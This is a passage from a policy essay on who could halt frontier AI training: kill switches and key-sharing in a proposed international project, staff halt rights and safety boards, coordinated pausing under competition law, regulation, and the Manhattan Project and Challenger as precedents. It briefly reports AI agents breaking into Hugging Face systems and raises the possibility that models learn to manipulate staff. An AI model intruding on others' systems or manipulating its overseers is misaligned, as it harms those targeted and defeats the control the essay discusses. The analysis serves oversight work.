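Control of the hardware may matter more than votes. Half of the project's computing power would be in the US and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the data centres. The draft doesn't say whether a leader would need anyone's permission to use them. If not, any of the nine founding members could halt training with a kill switch, even though only the US could halt it by its vote alone. If the nine judged warnings independently, letting any one of them halt training would catch nearly every true warning but also cause many needless halts.

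The switches seem to be meant more for betrayal by another member than for misalignment. MacAskill describes a variant in which a member would destroy its own chips if it thought other countries were breaking the agreement. Destroying billions of dollars' worth of chips is a poor response to a doubtful warning because it can't be undone. Leaders would probably use such a switch only when they were nearly certain, which they seldom will be. A switch that only cut the power would be much more useful, since a week's halt while engineers investigated would delay the project by only a week. The draft doesn't specify which kind the project would have.

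Giving nine leaders working switches would also conflict with security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a project run by the US government alone, whose data centres would have no connection to outside networks. That rules out a remote shutdown device, so even the President's order to halt would have to go through a person on site. For all nine leaders' switches to work, an international project would need either a link into every data centre, which attackers might also use, or trusted representatives of all nine governments at every site.

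MacAskill doubts that the US would accept the switches. In the variant he thinks it might accept, each founding member owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only those. He doesn't set the fractions. If they followed ownership of the project, the average founder other than the US would control about 2% of the chips. If they followed location, the eight founders other than the US would together control half. Destroying chips in the middle of a training run would delay it rather than halt it, because the project could restart from its last saved copy on the remaining chips. With half of the chips gone, the run would take roughly twice as long, which might still be a worthwhile delay.

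The project's security arrangements may give members a less drastic way to stop a model. The project would encrypt its models' weights and give each founding member a part, perhaps using Shamir's Secret Sharing, which splits a secret so that a chosen number of parts can recover it. If recovery took six parts out of nine, any four members could keep a model locked by withholding their parts, and they could release them later. The draft doesn't set the number of parts required, and withholding them wouldn't stop a model that was already unlocked and running.

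### What a few months would buy

The note's case for short pauses depends on what AI might do for safety research. MacAskill expects far more labour to go into safety once AI systems can work as researchers, so a month of delay then would achieve more than a month of delay earlier. He thinks these systems could help even if they weren't perfectly aligned, because the project could control them or pay them as long as they were only about as capable as people.

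This is a better argument for a planned pause than for a halt on a warning sign. If the warning concerns the model that was going to do the research, the project has to either do without that model's labour or rely on a system it now distrusts. It could use an older model instead, but it would get less done.

MacAskill later developed doubts about the project for two reasons. He now thinks it more likely than before that AI will speed up research on AI software only modestly, in which case there may be no short period when a few months matter so much. He also gives more weight to the possibility that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment, since customers don't want models that misbehave. The break-ins of 2026 are some evidence against this, because the labs responsible already had strong commercial reasons to prevent them.

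### Rules that make stopping the default

The rule could instead be that a project must stop unless somebody shows that it is safe to continue. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose such a rule for the only facility in the world that could legally develop advanced AI. The facility would start with models about as capable as existing ones, try to make them provably safe, and only then move slowly to more capable ones. If it couldn't prove that a model was safe, it would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough. It would also have a way to abort a training run that showed signs of dangerous capabilities.

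This rule is very strict, but Hausenloy and colleagues name nobody to judge the proof or give the order to abort. *Taking control* (2023), which restates the proposal, leaves it to world leaders and AI experts to determine that further work would be safe. It isn't clear what would happen if the leaders and experts disagreed. Nobody yet knows how to prove that a frontier model is safe, so MAGIC's members might have to wait many years. They might also settle for weaker proof, which would be hard to challenge without a named judge.

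Hastings-Woodhouse makes a much more specific proposal, in which any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately by telling a designated contact, the only other person needed to carry out the order. The contact would not interact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Toyota has a similar rule in its factories, where anyone on the production line can pull a cord to stop it.

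Keeping the run stopped would take approval from increasingly senior people. Within an hour, the person who raised the alarm might have to justify it in writing to the project's compliance and risk teams. If they found the threat credible, the case would go to a board of technical experts and a senior government official within several more hours. The President could also order a halt.

The board would have legally binding powers. A supermajority would have to approve a model before and after pretraining, before its use inside the project, and before it gained access to any new system or data. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe in a particular setting. If the board couldn't agree, the model would go no further. Nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so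 Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that pauses will probably be necessary.

The scheme is unclear about what happens between an emergency halt and the board's vote. A halt by junior staff needs senior approval to last beyond an initial period, perhaps an hour, but the board may also have to approve any restart by a supermajority. If senior staff are slow to respond, the run could restart after the hour or stay stopped until the board votes. Staying stopped is safer, but it would let one mistaken or malicious engineer delay the project by several days. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises the risk of sabotage and offers a weaker version in which staff may only request a halt, and the compliance or risk team must review the request quickly.

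An international project could adopt much of this without settling how governments should vote. A staff member's right to stop a run doesn't depend on who owns 52%, although the treaty would have to impose it on the company that does the development. The board would be harder to copy because nine governments would have to agree on its members, whereas in the American version Congress would give the board its powers and the President might nominate its members. If the governments chose members in proportion to ownership, the US would control the board as well.

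### Two governments with a veto each

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) hold that nobody should build the most capable systems yet. Their draft agreement bans training above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of the level at which members of Intelsat for AGI would need permission. The US and China would initially make up the agreement's Executive Council, which can act only unanimously.

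Training above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so either country could prevent a run from starting. A technical body would then monitor the run and could order a pause if the model showed worrying capabilities or behaviour. But each member of the Council could veto the technical body's decisions, so a country whose lab was training the model could cancel the pause even if the other country was alarmed.

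Emergency changes to the rules have a similar weakness. The head of the technical body can tighten the limits on training immediately, but the tighter limits expire after thirty days unless the Council approves them. If the US and China can't agree, the old limits return. The need for agreement also protects the original limits, because neither country can loosen them alone. The draft therefore works well for keeping limits that both governments have already accepted, but less well for tightening them when the governments disagree about a new warning.

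Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored joint development project as one possible condition for lifting their plan's limits, alongside years of proven success in alignment research. They would build the project once the danger had shrunk, whereas MacAskill would use one to get through the dangerous period. Scher and colleagues don't describe who would run their project or who could stop it.

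### Who ends a halt

Somebody must also decide when work can resume. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined what earlier treaties say about ending them, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change. None of them specifies the conditions for ending the treaty as a whole. They mainly cover a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

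One solution is to let a council of experts decide. Finke expects governments to resist this, because they may weigh the risks differently from the council and would see its verdict as a limit on their sovereignty. Companies with money at stake would also try to satisfy the wording of any condition without necessarily serving its purpose. Finke therefore recommends that the restrictions last for a fixed period, after which an organisation created at the start would set the conditions for relaxing them. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

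A halted project would face the same problem over weeks or months instead of years. Under the Intelsat for AGI draft, restarting a training run would be an ordinary decision, so the US could end any halt it did not want unless another member had physically disabled the chips.

### The host's leverage and the members' money

The US would have half of the data centres on its territory, with American police outside and probably an American company running them. If the US strongly wanted a training run to continue, it could keep foreign officials from reaching the kill switches. Hausenloy and colleagues would avoid this by choosing a neutral host, such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the US and China. But a small host might find it hard to resist pressure from either country, and MacAskill acknowledges that the US might not join a project that gave it less influence than his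 proposal does.

The other founders also have some leverage. Dutch and Japanese firms, for example, make equipment that chip factories can't run without. MacAskill lists the threat to withhold such supplies among the reasons the US might agree to share control, and a member could use the same threat to demand a halt. Withholding supplies would work slowly, however, because a training run uses chips that are already installed.

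Most members would have the same financial reason to oppose a halt. Under the draft, they share profits in proportion to their investment, so a halt would delay everyone's return. The governments meant to oversee the project are also its shareholders, and companies with non-voting shares would presumably lobby them to continue. None of the drafts covers money already spent or national prestige in much detail, and the space shuttle and the ITER fusion reactor are better evidence on both.

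### Bureaucracy, internal rivals and secrecy

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's paper on merging Western projects, expect a single project to be more bureaucratic than several. Bureaucracy would slow development, giving safety research more time, but it could also delay an order to halt. Governments can speed up urgent messages if they prepare for them. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an American alert system set up in 1959, which in its first year cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Getting nine governments to agree on a response would take longer than informing them, which is a good reason to let staff stop a run first and consult afterwards.

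A merger wouldn't remove all competition either. Hadshar and Davidson point out that teams within one project may still race each other. The Intelsat for AGI draft allows more than one contractor, and two companies competing for the next contract would each have a reason to play down a warning about their own model. But they would share an employer, who could stop both at the same time without worrying that either would win customers from the other.

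A single project has fewer outside critics, which may be a more serious problem. Hadshar and Davidson argue that with several projects, rivals have the expertise and motive to expose each other's malpractice, and may publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors. Outsiders do catch things that insiders miss, as Hugging Face did when it detected the intrusion by OpenAI's models.

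MAGIC's security rules would make this problem worse. Its scientists would work in separate compartments and sign secrecy agreements, which they could go to prison for breaking. They couldn't work on similar projects after leaving. These rules would make theft less likely, which matters because nobody could halt a stolen model. But they would also make it harder for a scientist to find out that a colleague has seen the same warning sign, or to tell anyone outside if the managers ignore it.

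To protect people who speak up, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a formal dissent process in which a representative argues the case for an anonymous objector. The anonymity matters because fear of retaliation has often deterred government employees from using such channels. Scher and colleagues go further, with clauses that cancel any contract forbidding workers to report violations and offer whistleblowers asylum abroad. The promise of asylum is probably more credible between rivals such as the US and China than among close allies, who might not want to embarrass each other.

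### If the project exists to beat China

All these rules depend on somebody in authority being willing to use them. Hadshar and Davidson warn that a government that has justified the merger as a race with China may find it politically harder to stop. Stopping would probably be hardest near the finish, when a pause would do the most good. The evidence for stopping might also be secret, in which case ministers would have to ask voters to take it on trust.

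Hastings-Woodhouse notes that in 2024 a US government commission on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, dedicated to racing to AGI. She also warns that when tests are inconclusive, fear of being overtaken may lead a project to accept some risk of catastrophe.

MacAskill argues that a monopoly would provide breathing space. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly argues that one government's project could apply a single set of thresholds for pausing without the risk that a less careful company would overtake it. Breathing space helps only a government that is willing to pause, and how long it lasts depends largely on China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the US and China paused together, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

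Including China would therefore give far more time than merging Western labs, and would remove the main political argument against using that time. The Intelsat for AGI draft invites China, but MacAskill also argues that the US should want the project because it would "entrench its dominance in AI". It would be hard to persuade Washington with that argument and still expect Beijing to join.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude, with little confidence, that merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They argue that any limits on a single project would be set by policy, and that a powerful project could abandon them more easily than a company can ignore its competitors. They think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. In one version they consider worth developing,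 there are still several labs, but each needs a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model.

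## How many competing labs could be stopped together

Making every lab get a central body's approval before training would take a law, and the United States, home to most of the leading labs, doesn't have one. Without one, the labs will stop together only if each chooses to, perhaps because they agreed beforehand on what would make them stop. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) calls *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) the most developed proposal for this.

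### When one lab's model fails a test

Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, when one lab's model fails a test for a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the other labs pause too. Felstead (2025) describes what work stops in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. The developer stops all training of the failed model, stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research. Once notified, the other developers stop work on their similar models and withhold related research. All of them wait until they have met the scheme's safety thresholds.

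An ordinary safety policy wouldn't stop labs whose own models had passed the tests. If those labs stop too, a lab that reports a failure doesn't fall behind them, so it has less reason to hide the failure or explain it away. But they would be stopping because of another lab's failure, and each could avoid stopping by claiming that its own models aren't similar. *Response to coordinated pausing*, a post on LessWrong, calls the lack of any measure of similarity probably the biggest obstacle apart from the tests themselves. Labs also keep their training methods secret, so even an honest lab might not know whether its model resembled the one that failed.

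The scheme responds to a model's capabilities rather than its tendencies. A threshold for hacking skill is easier to set than one for whether a model has aims of its own. Misalignment does the most harm in capable models, so capability tests would catch many of the cases that matter. Labs would still need another rule for alarming behaviour that these tests don't cover.

One objection, raised in a review posted with the LessWrong response, is that a lab may not need to stop developing a dangerous model as long as it doesn't deploy it. The Hugging Face break-in has made this objection much weaker, because about 95% of the agents in that test were running an internal research model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Another concern in the review is that labs might save up improvements during a pause and apply them all at once afterwards, making the next jump in capability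 larger and perhaps more dangerous.

### Four versions and the competition-law problem

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways of getting labs to follow the scheme. Felstead assesses each under American competition law.

| Version | Why a lab would pause | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Little, because the labs have no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with the other labs | High |
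| Mutual auditor | A separate contract with an auditor that all the labs use | Lower, but still real |
| Pausing requirements | A law or regulation | None |

The Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they generally condemn agreements between rivals to restrict output, regardless of their purpose. A contract between competing labs not to train or release models looks very much like such an agreement.

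Even if a court weighed the benefits, it might not count safety among them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence. Felstead thinks a court might treat a monitored pause in AI more favourably, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who have no dealings with the labs. But a lab's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who aren't bound by federal enforcement policy.

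The features that would make a pause hold, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, are also what a plaintiff would use to prove that the labs had an agreement. Alaga and Schuett suggest that labs could commit independently, without discussing their commitments or retaliating against labs that stayed out. That would be legally safer, but a lab could then leave whenever it liked.

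Alaga and Schuett prefer a common auditor or a legal requirement. The LessWrong response doubts there would be only one auditor, because auditing is profitable and other firms would enter the market. A lab could then hire the auditor most willing to accept the lab's own opinion of its models. An auditor that ordered a pause could expect its client to sue over lost profits.

Competition lawyers disagree about how serious the legal danger is. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* quotes David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the labs have limited their options by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed joint safety protocols with slower releases as a side effect.

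Officials have been wary of granting an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that a request for both regulation and an antitrust exemption sets off "all of my alarm bells", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, and he is probably right. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that companies sharing technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to break the law. But that statement doesn't necessarily cover the pace of development or the timing of releases, as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out. So a lab can probably warn its rivals about a dangerous model, but it is much less clear that they may all agree to stop.

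The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, and in 2026 they asked the public whether to issue new ones. Clear guidance would help, though it wouldn't prevent lawsuits by states or private companies. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October 2026, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together.

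### Promises that depend on rivals

Labs have also made promises individually, in responsible scaling policies and similar documents. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, describes these commitments as often vague first attempts that companies would try out and revise. Anthropic has since revised an important one, its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped this pledge for cases in which Anthropic has no significant lead over a competitor.

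Anthropic's rule would oblige it to pause only if it were well ahead of other labs. This is understandable, since a lab that stops alone may only let a less careful one take the lead. But American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom be far enough ahead for the rule to apply. Even if every lab adopted the rule, it would bind at most one of them at a time, and the others could continue after a warning without breaking any promise.

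In June 2026 Anthropic made a different conditional promise, saying it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. If there were four such developers, each with an independent 70% chance of stopping, the chance that all four would stop would be 24%. If every lab made Anthropic's promise, they could all keep it while continuing development, each waiting for the others to stop. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* calls the promise "a pledge that never has to be kept", on the grounds that one of the rivals will never stop.

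In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms sustain restraint by making it conditional on each other's behaviour, so a conditional promise to stop can work if the labs can watch each other and agree on when to stop. So far they can do neither very well. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter asked all labs to pause large training runs for six months. It attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no lab paused. Felstead attributes this to a lack of confidence that the others would follow. Three years later, leaders and employees of several labs signed a letter acknowledging that every company and every country faces pressure not to slow down alone. The tools for coordinating still don't exist, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

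OpenAI's charter contains an older promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI has suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but it has never otherwise specified how close a project would have to be or which projects would qualify. Felstead notes that assisting a competitor could also break competition law, because it would presumably require an agreement.

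In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs make a more measurable promise not to cross a common limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The limit would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*).

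Lower perplexity means better prediction. Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) gives OpenAI's perplexity figures on a logarithmic scale, with about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. Powerful abilities in hacking and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and Pachocki expects new ones between 0.68 and 0.7.

A numerical limit leaves labs less room for excuses, but Pachocki himself lists problems with a perplexity limit. Labs use different data to train and test their models, so they would have to agree on how to compare results. Letting a model reason step by step also makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. He didn't say where the first limit should be. If the labs did agree on one, they would be making a pausing agreement and taking on the legal risk that involves.

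### A law that could order a halt

A legal requirement would remove much of this difficulty, because labs that obey the law aren't conspiring and don't have to trust each other to stop. Amodei had already called for mandatory testing in June 2026, for risks that included cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November essay outlines a broader law. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, quotes its main provisions:

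- Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally.
- Government agencies, or testers they had licensed, would test the models.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- The government could block both releases and internal training or use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Significantly more capable new models would go through a waiting period of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend substantially.

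The waiting period would give evaluators and officials time to examine a model before the model began work on its successor. If evaluators found something worrying on day 50, the agency could extend the period instead of banning the model. Officials would probably find an extension easier to justify than a ban if the evidence was doubtful.

Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary decisions. That makes sense for a planned release, but it could take weeks, and a model that is breaking into other companies' computers needs to be stopped within hours. The law would have to allow emergency orders that take effect immediately, with a hearing afterwards. It should also prevent labs from choosing their own testers. Otherwise, the most lenient licensed tester would get the most business, as the LessWrong response predicts for private auditors.

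OpenAI's 2026 legislative proposal would bar states from making their own rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the proposal for specifying this ban in far more detail than the danger thresholds or the institutions that would assess models. Amodei would leave states free to go further in most areas. He would also keep companies liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they had complied with the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points but adds that liability alone isn't enough.

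### Capping research instead of judging models

The AI Futures Project, where Eli Lifland works, prefers a cap on the computing power that labs use for AI research and development. Lifland supports letting the government block models because he thinks that is better than trusting companies to judge the risks of their own work. But he sees no way to avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

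A cap would need fewer such judgements. An official enforcing it would have to find out how much computing power a lab had used for research, whereas blocking a model would mean predicting how it might behave while the lab's own experts argued that it was safe. A cap could also apply to every lab at once, without anyone having to prove that a particular model was dangerous. It resembles the common rule on research in Gan's model, which reduced the risk much more than forcing labs to spend more on safety did.

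However, a cap would slow the labs without making them respond to a warning. Officials could turn it into a halt by cutting it to zero, but deciding when would require the same disputed judgements. Labs would also argue about what counted as research, because they can use the same chips to serve customers, train models and test them for safety. Finke adds that AI would still improve under limits on training, through better data and algorithms. Officials would therefore need to lower a cap from time to time to keep its effect constant.

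In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose setting thresholds in advance for when automated AI research becomes severely risky. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources away from the most dangerous research. They chose this gentler approach over a cap partly because they worry that someone could misuse a new regulator.

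Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, has the same worry about Amodei's plan. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure, and complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who would control the kill switch. He also expects the largest labs to write the rules and shut out smaller companies. Aidan Gomez of the Canadian AI company Cohere has also objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies".

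If a regulator missed a true warning, each lab could still stop itself, as it can now, so Le Pogam's description doesn't fit that case. It better fits a regulator that abuses its power, for example by blocking a company the president dislikes. Clear procedures and appeals to the courts would reduce this danger but not eliminate it.

In the near term, the regulator seems more likely to do too little. President Trump dismissed the idea of pacing the frontier in September, saying "whoever wins AI, wins", and a federal agency would probably answer to his administration. Political leaders would then decide whether inspected labs had to stop, as they would in a project owned by governments. But the regulator would not own shares in the labs, whereas the members of MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI would lose profits whenever they ordered a halt.

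### What officials can order today

At the end of 2026, nobody can order all the leading labs to stop training. According to Felstead, Anthropic acknowledged in June that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical capacity to decide when a model is too dangerous to build or deploy.

European Union law goes furthest. The AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks to evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report on them. Under Article 93, the European Commission may ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a company that refuses. The Commission could therefore press for a rollback in Europe. But the article doesn't mention training runs, and a lab that withdrew its model from European customers could keep using it for its own research in California.

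American state laws mainly require openness. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York require frontier developers to test their models, publish a summary of the results, and explain how they evaluate catastrophic risks, though New York's law doesn't take effect until January 2027. These laws can alert officials to a warning sign, but neither requires a lab to have a licence to train, so officials can't stop training by withdrawing one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which follows state legislation up to June 2026, finds that the strictest bills failed and that the ones that passed mostly matched what the industry already did.

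The White House Accord on Super Intelligence includes more of the leading companies but has less force. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it with President Trump on September 29, 2026. It sets up four layers of oversight but relies on companies to regulate themselves. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that nobody can enforce it in court.

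Embedded evaluators don't have the power to stop work either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives them the job of checking that a company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents and helping to assess alignment. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

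### If Chinese labs stay outside

Amodei's law would apply only to American labs. Freedom Bunker reports that Chinese labs released the weights of new flagship models nearly every month in 2026, and that a Moonshot AI model came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index in November. A single index is weak evidence of how close Chinese labs are to American ones, and Finke assumes an American lead of about seven months.

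Even seven months is short compared with what advocates of slowing down say they need. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, spent well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He hopes to preserve the American lead by restricting chip exports. He regards a full pause as infeasible and undesirable because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, so the United States would need a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have American labs resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. The two men therefore disagree largely about how long alignment will take. If Lifland is right, even a very strong regulator could not make a halt by American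 labs alone last long enough.

A lab that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, but once the lab has published the weights, anyone with a copy can keep using the model. An inspector in Beijing with full legal powers could therefore stop a lab's next training run but could do almost nothing about weights it published last month.

The United States and China are planning a hotline for reporting AI incidents as a first step. It would help the two countries warn each other, but wouldn't oblige either to respond. ABC News summarises several stronger agreements that Amodei has sketched. He considers a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He argues that a country would give up little by slowing from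 "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". It would give up much more by stopping completely, so a coordinated halt would be harder to negotiate than any of these agreements.

Kill switches like those in the Intelsat for AGI draft would apply only to the countries that joined. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, according to Finke, so an outsider with enough chips might need little longer to start a large training run.

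## Large single programmes that were warned

A kill switch makes a halt possible, but we can't observe whether the leaders of a government-run AI project would use one, because no such project exists. Governments have, however, run other large and dangerous programmes without a competitor at home, and for several of them we know fairly well who raised an alarm and what happened next. Of the four in the table, only ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in France, stopped before a disaster, and it stopped because an outside regulator refused to let it continue.

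| Programme | Warning | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Evidence by late 1944 that Germany had no atomic bomb | None before the bombing of Japan in August 1945 |
| Space Shuttle | Damage to booster seals from 1981, and engineers' objections the night before a launch in January 1986 | None until the loss of Challenger, then 32 months |
| Soviet RBMK reactors | An accident in 1975 and a flaw in the shutdown system found in 1983 | None until Chernobyl in 1986, then modifications and some cancellations |
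| ITER | Manufacturing defects and an incomplete safety case | The regulator withheld permission in January 2022 and still had not given it at the end of 2024 |

### The Manhattan Project without its rival

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began as a race against Nazi Germany. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined it because he wanted the Allies to be able to deter Hitler from using a German bomb. In late 1944 he learned that Germany had given up its own project long before. He resigned and returned to England before Christmas. He first explained his reasons publicly some forty years later, in *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985).

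Like Rotblat, the project's leaders knew that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. In November 1944 an intelligence mission working for General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, found papers in Strasbourg that showed this. President Roosevelt could have stopped the work or slowed it down, but it continued at full speed through Germany's surrender in May 1945 to the first test in July and the bombing of Japan in August.

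By then the leaders had other reasons to continue. The war with Japan was not over, and according to Rotblat, Groves had said over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. Most of the project's plants had also been built, so finishing a bomb would cost only a fraction of the total. The project therefore did not slow down when it lost its only serious rival. An AI project that governments founded to beat China might likewise continue after its leaders learned that China had fallen behind.

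Rotblat had stayed longer than he was comfortable with. *Joseph Rotblat*, a biographical essay, quotes him as saying that he could not rule out the Germans finding a shortcut. His departure had no effect on the project. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so they could not consider his argument. He later wrote that many who shared his doubts stayed from scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work, and that others feared for their careers. In 1945 other scientists on the project appealed to the government. According to Physics Today's *The early days of Pugwash*, officials ignored both an appeal and a later petition by the physicist Leo Szilard. The petition never reached President Truman.

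These people objected to the bomb's purpose and use, and the government had purposes of its own. None of them was warning that the bomb would escape its makers' control. The Manhattan Project is therefore good evidence that a project can continue after its justification has gone, but weaker evidence of how its leaders would have treated signs of a coming accident.

### The Space Shuttle's seals

The Space Shuttle's managers had a technical warning that grew worse for four years. Each solid-fuel booster was built in segments, with rubber O-rings in the joints to keep the burning gas inside. After the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one of the rings, which was not supposed to happen.

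The Rogers Commission, a presidential inquiry, later concluded in its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* that NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, were slow to accept that the joint was faulty. Even after they accepted this, they left the joint unfixed and came to regard it as an acceptable flight risk. As the damage became more frequent and severe, NASA played it down in briefings for management.

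The programme had a formal way to stop flying. In July 1985 NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, placed a constraint on further launches because of seal damage. Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, then waived it for six flights in a row. The officials above him who made the final decision to launch didn't know about the constraint.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this pattern normalisation of deviance. People gradually come to treat a departure from their own standards as normal because it has not yet led to disaster. Vaughan developed the idea in a study of the Shuttle, published ten years after the accident and discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Using interviews and NASA's records, she found that the engineers and managers had mostly followed their rules. At each review they analysed the latest damage, decided that the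 seals still had a margin of safety, and started the next review from that decision. They came to treat flights that returned with a scorched ring as evidence that scorched rings were safe.

Vaughan's evidence is one very detailed history, written by someone who knew how it ended, so we can't use it to judge how common the pattern is. The pattern does fit the six waivers well. AI developers could easily make the same mistake, because a lab may see its models misbehave in hundreds of tests without anyone coming to harm.

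### The night before the launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers warned NASA by teleconference against launching the shuttle Challenger the next morning. Forecasters expected much colder weather than at any earlier launch, and the engineers feared the cold would stiffen the O-rings and stop them from sealing. The company recommended in writing that NASA not launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the seals on the coldest previous flight.

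Marshall's managers challenged the data. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reports that NASA officials later said it "didn't hold together". Their objection had some merit, since one of the damaged seals came from a warm day. But during the call, both sides compared only the flights that had suffered damage. When investigators later added the undamaged flights, they found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

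Thiokol's managers then left the call for about half an hour to confer. One senior executive told the head of engineering to think like a manager rather than an engineer. The company reversed its recommendation although its engineers still objected, and NASA accepted the reversal.

Thiokol could probably have stopped the launch by holding firm, because a senior Marshall official had said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. The burden of proof seems to have decided the matter. NASA's reviews normally required engineers to show that a flight was safe, but that night Thiokol's engineers felt they had to prove it was unsafe. They didn't have enough evidence to do that, and people who see an early warning sign seldom do.

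The Rogers Commission found that the people with the final say knew neither about the written recommendation nor about the engineers' continuing opposition, and thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. The Los Angeles Times reported that William Lucas, the head of Marshall, said the "reporting chain" did not require him to pass on Thiokol's concerns. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms this was a hierarchy, and the warning got past neither Thiokol's executives nor Marshall's managers. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, adds that Thiokol's engineers had been discussing the joints for years, especially how they behaved in the cold, so the problem was not new to the people who overruled them.

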